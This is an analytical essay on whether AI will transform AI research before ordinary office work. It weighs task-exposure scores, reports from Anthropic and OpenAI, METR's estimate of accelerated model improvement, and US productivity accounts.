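In laboratory science, experiments tend to interrupt AI's work. AI may design a study in minutes, but someone then has to prepare the samples, and cells have to grow or patients have to respond to treatment, before AI can analyse the results and design the next study. Faster reasoning does little to shorten these waits. The exposure scores only roughly reflect this difference between fields. Chemists score 0.385 and microbiologists 0.393, compared with 0.700 for physicists and 1.000 for mathematicians.

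Mathematicians rarely need anything physical to test an idea, and experiments in AI research are computer programs. An AI system can write the program, run it, read the results and plan the next experiment without a person doing any physical work, although it may have to wait for chips. Erdil and Barnett's strongest evidence, the physical work of medical scientists, therefore has little bearing on AI research, the field that matters most to the software feedback loop.

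O\*NET is too coarse to show what AI researchers do. Its closest occupation is computer and information research scientists, whose tasks include analysing problems to find solutions involving hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a more detailed list of over sixty tasks. A summary on the website Envisioning gives its six categories as deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Running includes monitoring training runs and restoring them when they fail, maintaining large clusters of chips and keeping AI services available to customers. People can do most of this work through a computer, though replacing a broken chip has to be done by hand.

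Judgement may be harder for AI to acquire. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code, without a clear measure of success. Some tasks also depend on what researchers call taste, such as deciding whether a promising training method is worth a much larger and more expensive test. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) makes a similar distinction for social science, which is also mostly desk work. It ranks running regressions and making charts as the easiest tasks to automate and finding new research questions as the hardest, and calls the judgement behind those questions irreducibly human. That is a strong claim to base on a classification of tasks. Even if it is true, finding questions might take only 5 percent of researchers' time, in which case AI could raise output up to 20-fold by doing the rest.

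Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works with little or no human involvement. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work. At 4, AI completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. This scale can show progress that a count of fully automated tasks would miss. If AI reached level 4 on sixty equally long tasks and supervision took a tenth of the original time, researchers would be ten times as productive even though no task was fully automated. If AI reached level 5 on half the tasks and did nothing for the others, they would be only twice as productive.

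Epoch AI calls the ratings quite subjective. It compiled the list from published research and brainstorming, and warns that future AI might do research in ways that don't resemble human work. For example, AI systems may not need to write memos summarizing results if they can share information in other ways. AI might therefore greatly speed up research without doing every task on the list, because some tasks would no longer be needed.

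### Reasons to expect early automation

Critics of Erdil and Barnett give several reasons why AI might transform AI research early, even if the work demands difficult skills. Some of these reasons distinguish research from ordinary office work better than others.

One reason AI research might be automated early is that AI researchers are very well paid. If capable AI systems are expensive to run at first, companies will use them to replace the most costly labour. An AI worker that costs $200,000 a year would save money if it replaced a researcher who costs $600,000, but would lose money if it replaced a bookkeeper who costs $60,000. However, the same calculation applies to well-paid lawyers and bankers. On the 2023 labels, the highest-paid fifth of American workers have an average exposure of 0.498, compared with 0.177 for the lowest-paid fifth, so there would be plenty of other expensive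 work for AI to do. The difference in pay also matters less as AI gets cheaper. If an AI worker cost $10,000 a year, replacing the bookkeeper would save money too, and there are far more bookkeepers than AI researchers.

Exceptional ability also matters more in research than in most office jobs. A brilliant scientist may make discoveries that an average one never would, while a brilliant payroll clerk produces much the same payroll as a competent one. This is a good reason to use AI for research once it reasons better than the best people, but it may delay AI's use in research until then. If a few outstanding researchers produce most of the progress, adding thousands of mediocre AI researchers won't help much, whereas a mediocre AI clerk could already do useful work.

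Researchers can tolerate many failures because one good idea can be worth more than the cost of testing all the bad ones. If one in 100 of AI's ideas works and each costs $100 to test, a success costs about $10,000. A payroll system that gets 99 percent of payments right would underpay or overpay ten people every month at a firm with 1,000 employees. An AI that often fails is therefore more useful in research than in much office work, but only where tests are cheap. If each test uses $1 million of computing power, a success costs $100 million at the same success rate, and in medicine a failed idea can also harm patients. Some office work is also easy to check. Accounts have to balance, and a company can test two versions of an advertisement on a few thousand customers.

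Light regulation is a weaker reason. No law requires a licensed human to design a training algorithm, whereas many countries require one to approve a prescription or sign an audit. But most clerks, marketers and customer service staff don't need a licence either, so light regulation distinguishes AI research from medicine and parts of law and finance more than from routine office work. The argument also doesn't apply to clinical research, where regulators and ethics committees have to approve trials. Governments might regulate automated AI research more strictly if they came to see it as dangerous.

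AI developers' clearest advantage is that they know their own work. They own years of code and experimental records, can train AI on them and can ask their own researchers why a result looks wrong. A developer that wants to automate insurance claims has to obtain another company's records and learn rules that its staff may never have written down. This is a reason to expect AI research to change before much office work. But AI developers may not have recorded everything their researchers do either, and their competitors in office software have studied clerical work for decades. The advantage also doesn't extend to chemistry or biology, where AI developers are outsiders too.

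Together, these reasons make it quite plausible that AI research will be among the first kinds of skilled work that AI transforms. They give much less support to the claim about research as a whole, because cheap tests, light regulation and inside knowledge are all less common in laboratories. AI could take over most AI research while chemists still spend much of their week at the bench. Whether AI replaces clerks before AI researchers or chemists may depend more on how quickly firms reorganize than on what AI can do.

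### Being first and adding most to growth

The order in which AI automates jobs doesn't determine which of them adds most to growth. Suppose AI raises researchers' output by the 1.75-fold limit and expands the ordinary workforce by 10 percent. No researcher has lost a job, and by Erdil and Barnett's standard AI has not automated research. With a research elasticity of 0.3, the faster research would eventually raise economic output by about 18 percent, while the additional ordinary work would raise it by 6 percent. With an elasticity of 0.12, the faster research would add about 7 percent. Research could therefore contribute more than ordinary work long before AI can do all of the research.

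A head start in research would have a limited effect on growth, because at the pace calculated earlier, only about 14 percent of the eventual gain from research would arrive in the first five years. That would be roughly 2.4 percent of output with the higher elasticity and 0.9 percent with the lower one, while the 6 percent from ordinary work could arrive almost at once. If AI began to expand the ordinary workforce much faster after those five years, research would have contributed first but would not have produced most of the growth.

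AI could automate routine jobs first and add very little to growth by doing so. Even automating all data entry could have little effect, because AI workers equal to 1 percent of the workforce add only about 0.6 percent to output, even if everyone they replace finds equally productive work.

An AI developer might automate its own laboratory before AI replaces any shop assistants. Even then, most of the resulting growth could come years later, from shops, offices and warehouses that use the systems the laboratory produced.

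## What has AI automated so far, in research and in ordinary work?

By late 2026, AI had changed work at the companies that build it far more than work elsewhere. It wrote most of the new code at Anthropic, while nine in ten executives in an earlier survey by Yotzov and colleagues reported that it had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firms. This looks like the head start that the argument from timing predicts. But writing code is only one part of research, and most of the evidence about how much faster research has become comes from the AI companies themselves.

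### What AI companies report

Before February 2025, Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote only a few percent of the code added to the company's codebase. By May 2026 it wrote more than 80 percent, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Some of the extra work also wouldn't have been worth a person's time. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would probably never have paid someone to do it, so the fixes were presumably worth less to the company than four years' salary.

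Anthropic has also estimated how much of its whole research effort AI carries out, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 to 5. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means level 4, at which a person only supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, with level 3 meaning that AI does large parts of a task under close direction. AI had not reached level 5, full autonomy, in any area that Anthropic measured. Anthropic based these figures on internal records, such as Slack messages, which the public can't check.

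These percentages are compatible with very different gains in speed. Suppose they refer to working time, and that supervising a task at level 4 takes a tenth of the time researchers once spent doing it. If nothing else got faster, researchers would produce about 1.3 times as much as before. If AI also doubled their speed on the other 74 percent of the work, they would produce about 2.5 times as much. Most of the difference comes from tasks on which AI only collaborates, which the headline figure of 26 percent excludes.

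OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were using AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a computer, for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each day they worked themselves.

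eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that that ratio measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a mistaken approach adds as much to the total as one that solves the problem in the same time. A researcher who starts four agents on the same question and keeps the best answer uses four times as much agent time as one who starts a single agent.

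OpenAI's other measures have similar problems. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but the company's computing power had also grown significantly since 2025. Agents seem to be especially good at fixing problems with research software. Attendance fell at regular sessions that several teams held to help researchers with such problems, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of what agents wrote.

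People also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the tasks that agents completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim, since its definition of an intern includes human direction. But the interventions took some of researchers' attention, and the published figures don't show how much.

Choosing what to work on seems to be harder for AI than carrying out the work. Anthropic reports that Claude is much worse than skilled people at judging which goals to pursue. To track progress, the company collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked newer models what they would have done next. Its best model in November 2025 made a better suggestion than the researcher 51 percent of the time, and its best model in April 2026 did so 64 percent of the time. Because Anthropic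 chose moments when people had gone wrong, the results don't show that the model has better judgement overall. Another limitation is that a separate copy of Claude decided which suggestion was better.

AI gets much better results when someone else has set a clear goal. In one test, Anthropic asks each new model to make a small training program run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about threefold in May 2025 to about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

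In another project, Claude agents studied how a weaker AI model could reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best possible performance. Two human researchers who spent about a week on the problem closed 23 percent. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

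### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The most independent evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes how a small team reviewed internal test scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team measured progress with Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

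Anthropic's models were improving about 90 percent faster than before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, and it guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of it. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* quotes this estimate. If the guess is right, AI assistance was making the models improve about 70 percent faster than they used to.

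Software progress must have sped up by more than this, because the index also rises when developers train larger models. Suppose better software and growing training compute each supplied half of the earlier progress. If compute's contribution didn't change, software would have had to improve 2.8 times as fast as before for total progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

Lorica notes that the 1.9 figure varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The figure may fall because Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, on which AI may be improving faster than on messier work.

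In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Zvi observes that a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, followed by progress at the usual rate, could explain the data from public models alone. The three internal models that Anthropic finished training between July and October make that explanation much harder to defend, but nobody outside the company can test them.

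Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. Those using the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, in what The Indian Express describes as informal Slack polls and interviews. This was twice the gain they had reported for an earlier model a few months before. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assessed a previous Anthropic report, had already warned that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get.

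Even if the 12-fold figure were accurate, progress need not be 12 times as fast. In the earlier formula for research labour and experimental compute, suppose that researchers initially account for a third of costs, the elasticity of substitution is 0.7 and experimental compute stays fixed. Twelve times as much labour then raises research input only about 1.8-fold, or about 2.3-fold if the elasticity is 1. Large gains for individual researchers are therefore compatible with a modest speed-up for the company. The comparison is rough because the 12-fold gain applies to the newest model, while the 1.9 figure covers a whole year.

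METR's independence had limits. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that explaining what drives the speed-up could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, including that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

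The missing evidence matters most for predictions. METR saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Zvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the question that divides Erdil and Barnett from their critics. They have some reason to, because METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold for the year.

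METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold, but agrees that catastrophic risks from those models were low. This evidence does not show that the acceleration would sustain itself, because METR compared two periods at a growing company, and the 15 percent threshold discussed earlier assumes no growth in hardware or human researchers.

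### How much AI can do alone

Ramez Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* uses OpenAI's figures to argue that AI is much further from doing research alone than benchmarks suggest. Without human intervention, OpenAI's agents completed only 86 percent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. The longest tasks on which they succeeded 80 percent of the time would take a person about 15 minutes. METR's equivalent estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, on METR's own coding tasks, was three hours, or 12 times as long.

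Part of this gap comes from comparing different tasks, as Naam acknowledges. METR's tasks have clear instructions and results that can be checked automatically, while a researcher's request may depend on months of earlier work. Interventions are also an imperfect measure of failure, since a researcher may step in either because an agent is stuck or because a first result has changed her mind about what she wants.

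Naam finds that the 15-minute figure was about the same in July as over the first seven months of the year, whereas OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose. OpenAI also says researchers have been giving agents more complex work. If tasks of the same length have become harder, agents could have improved somewhat even with a flat success rate.

An 86 percent success rate is a serious obstacle to full autonomy. If a project consists of 20 such tasks in a row, and one failure ruins it, an agent working alone would finish only about 5 percent of projects. But a researcher who notices each failure would have to step in only about three times per project. The agent could therefore save a human researcher a great deal of time even if it were useless on its own. This helps reconcile Naam's evidence with METR's. Naam mainly describes how far AI is from working alone, while METR found that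 most of the speed-up came from people using AI as an assistant.

They differ more about what comes next. Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. His estimate is much more pessimistic than the main calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, but close to what their method gives if AI only quadruples the productivity of staff who make up a third of research input. METR's later assessment gives a reason to think the loop is stronger than Naam assumed.

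Noahpinion describes a similar disagreement among economists and commentators. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Dwarkesh Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could practise on problems with checkable answers. His comparison seems right for small experiments with a clear score, such as speeding up a training program, which Claude made 52 times as fast. It is less convincing for decisions to commit months of computing power to one large training run, because AI gets few chances to practise making them.

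*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested whether agents could do a whole piece of AI research. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' results. Another attempt at one of the papers, with an OpenAI model, ended similarly.

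Two cases are too few to estimate how often agents fail. Judges who have worked on a question themselves may prefer their own approach, but they also know the question better than almost anyone else. Their verdict fits the pattern at Anthropic and OpenAI, where agents are strong at carrying out experiments but weaker at deciding what would count as a good answer. Claude Opus 4.8 is already far behind the internal models that METR studied, so the result may not hold for long.

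### Mathematics and laboratory science

AI's recent discoveries outside AI research have mostly come in fields where people or computers can check the answer quickly. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* gives the example of the Erdős problems, mathematical questions left by Paul Erdős, some of which had been open for decades. AI agents have been solving several of them a month. Naam mentions OpenAI's announcement of an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow and are the subject of one of the best-known open problems in mathematics.

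In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include a proof written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. OpenAI warned that results without such a proof could contain errors, so they are better treated as claims than as discoveries until mathematicians have examined them. Even when there is a Lean proof, a person still has to confirm that the computer checked the statement mathematicians care about and that the result is new.

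Checking could become a bottleneck. If each of 300 manuscripts took an expert 40 hours to check, the total would be 12,000 hours, or about six years of full-time work for one person. The number of manuscripts is also a poor guide to economic growth. A new theorem may eventually improve engineering or software, but most won't affect economic output for years, if ever.

Progress is harder to demonstrate in laboratory science. A randomized trial with 153 novices tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped them carry out a series of laboratory procedures. Of those who could use AI, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed the main tasks, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) of those who could use only the internet. The trial found no sign of a large benefit, but with so few successes it couldn't rule out a moderate one.

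Professional scientists might benefit much more than novices, because they already know how to handle samples and can recognize bad advice. They could also use AI for work away from the bench. Anthropic reports that Claude is beginning to reduce the time and computing expertise needed for complex tasks in the life sciences, including protein design. Anthropic is describing its own product, however, and acknowledges that results in experimental fields are more complex and expensive to verify. So far, the evidence for a head start is strong in programming and mathematics but weak in the laboratory sciences, where most of the hoped-for new medicines and materials would come from.

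### Programming and office work

Programming is a large part of ordinary business as well as a research skill. Demirer, Musolff and Yang find that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match.

The first two figures could fit together if coding used to take up about 36 percent of the work. Making coding 2.8 times as fast would then raise releases by 30 percent, provided the other work took as long as before. That other work would include deciding what to build, reviewing code and testing it with users. The lack of additional downloads is a bigger problem for growth. A company that releases more software without attracting more customers may be working faster without producing much more value, although updates could still benefit existing users.

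Human review has also become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude produces more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Research and ordinary programming therefore both show large gains in the step that AI does well and smaller gains in the finished product. Comparing Anthropic's eightfold rise in code with a 30 percent rise in releases elsewhere would be misleading. The closest research equivalent of a release is better AI, and METR estimates that AI is improving at 1.9 times its earlier pace.

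People are also giving coding agents more valuable work. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 users of Claude Code, its coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated value of the typical task rose by about 25 percent, with increases in almost every kind of work. Anthropic estimated value by comparing tasks with freelance job postings, so the estimates reflect what an employer might once have paid a person. The work could be worth much less once anyone can have it done cheaply. The Next Web reports that Claude Code alone accounts for 4.5 percent of changes to public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub.

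Some evidence also supports the idea that AI can do clerical tasks early. Anthropic combined data on how people use Claude with data on how often it succeeds, and found that it was proficient in large parts of the work of both data entry keyers and database architects, whose job is much more skilled. As with OpenAI's researchers, success became less common as tasks got longer. Neither kind of work seems clearly ahead in automation when tasks are short, well defined and can be done on a computer.

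The wider economy has changed more slowly. The share of US firms using AI rose from 18 percent to 22 percent in eight months, according to Census Bureau figures reported in August 2026. This is faster than most business technologies spread, but a firm that writes an occasional email with AI counts as much as one that has reorganized around it. The share of firms is also a poor guide to the share of workers, because a few large companies employ many people.

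Executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over three years, or a little under 0.5 percent a year. That is small compared with what AI developers claim, but about as much as all formal research has contributed to yearly growth in US output per hour, on the best estimate given earlier. If the executives are right and their firms are typical, even a disappointing rollout of AI in ordinary work could rival the historical contribution of research.

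The rollout might also speed up suddenly. Noahpinion argues that firms usually adopt a technology once it becomes useful enough to pay for itself, and that it then raises productivity in that line of work quickly, but the gains soon end. It cites studies of electrification and computer-controlled machines. If AI follows the same pattern, nine in ten executives could report no effect shortly before many of them report a large one. That would support the view that broad automation will matter most, but we can't tell from the survey whether it will happen.

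### AI in the growth accounts

Total factor productivity (TFP) didn't grow unusually fast in 2025. It should have if AI had already made the economy much more productive. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives these figures for US private nonfarm business, in percentage points a year.

| Source of growth | 2007–2019 | 2019–2025 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
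| Capital deepening | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Workforce skills | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| TFP | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Growth in output per hour | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.2 |

TFP growth in 2025 was slightly below its average of 0.9 percent since 1987, and about half the rate of the year before. A single year is weak evidence, particularly because the 2025 figures are preliminary and TFP growth varies a lot from year to year. TFP has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous 12 years, but companies did not yet use AI widely for much of the time since 2019. The figures end before 2026, when the internal models that METR studied came into use.

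The accounts show that capital deepening contributed more than TFP in 2025. Sytsma's comparison, described at the start, makes the recent increase in capital deepening look larger than the Bureau's comparison does, because it starts from a much lower figure for 2010–2019. The Bureau's earlier period includes the financial crisis, when companies cut working hours faster than they retired machines, which pushed up capital per hour.

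The available figures don't show how much of the capital deepening of 2025 came from data centres. For the latest year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics divides capital into only six broad types instead of 90, and computers don't have their own category. The detailed figures for 2024 show that hardware contributed surprisingly little to capital deepening that year.

| Source of capital deepening in 2024 | Contribution (percentage points) |
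|---|---|
| Computers, communications and other information equipment | 0.1 |
| Research and development | 0.3 |
| Software and artistic works | 0.4 |
| All other capital, including buildings | 0.3 |

Information equipment contributed 0.5 points a year in the 1990s, five times as much as in 2024. The stock of computers grew 28.6 percent a year then, but 5.0 percent in 2024. Official price statistics may miss some of the improvement in AI chips, in which case the stock grew faster. But on the published figures, software and research contributed much more to capital deepening than computers did, at least until 2024.

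Research contributed more than usual that year. Companies' own research capital added 0.3 points, and the estimated spillovers from private research added another 0.3. Public research would add 0.19 if it kept contributing at its recent rate, for a total of 0.79 points. But output per hour also grew unusually fast, so research's share was 26 percent, almost the same as its long-run share of about a quarter. The Bureau's method uses a fixed 30 percent return, so these figures wouldn't show it if AI were making research more productive.

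Spending on AI enters the national accounts much earlier than its results do. GDP includes investment but subtracts imports, because it measures what a country produces. If a company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, investment rises by $10 billion but GDP rises by only $4 billion. Counting investment without subtracting imports would therefore make AI's contribution to growth look two and a half times as large. Both figures measure the building of AI, and would be the same even if the data centre never did anything useful.

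In growth accounts, a finished data centre counts as capital whether its chips run AI research experiments or answer customers' questions about insurance, so early growth from AI may look like capital deepening. If a developer installs the chips before it has enough customers, capital rises faster than output and TFP falls. Heavy investment in AI could therefore have lowered TFP growth in 2025, though nobody can tell from these accounts whether it did.

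Research is also hard to separate from other investment when AI companies develop their own software. The Bureau used to count research on software for a company's own use as software, but now counts it as research and development. If an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company to run experiments, the rent can count towards the developer's research while the chips count as the cloud company's capital, and neither entry measures whether the experiments succeeded.

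### What people pay AI to do

If most AI revenue came from research, that would support the view that AI is most valuable in research. But there are no reliable published figures that separate revenue from research and revenue from other uses. Companies usually report revenue by product, and studies of use classify what people ask AI to do but not what they do with the result.

Coding is the largest known use of Claude. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that coding made up about 44 percent of the traffic from businesses and developers who connect their own software to Claude, and 36 percent of use on Anthropic's website. Administrative tasks were also common. These 2025 figures can't be divided into research and other work, because an AI engineer improving a training method may write almost the same request as a bank employee improving a fraud filter.

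Nearly eight in ten of the business interactions were automated, meaning the company handed the task to Claude instead of working through it with Claude. That share is much larger than the 26 percent of research that Claude leads at Anthropic, but the two figures measure different things. A business might automate one short step, such as sorting incoming emails, thousands of times a day, while a research project that Claude leads may involve hundreds of steps.

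Revenue also excludes AI companies' use of their own models, which is the use most relevant to the software feedback loop. According to OpenAI, by mid-August 2026 its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000. Average use must therefore have been at least $940 a day, or $235,000 a year for someone who works 250 days. For every 1,000 people in the research organization, that would be at least $235 million a year.

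These prices overstate the cost to OpenAI because they include its profit. They also leave out the computing power used for experiments and training, which would add to the resources going into research. A company could devote half its computing power to its own research and still earn nearly all its revenue from office work, as Erdil and Barnett predicted.
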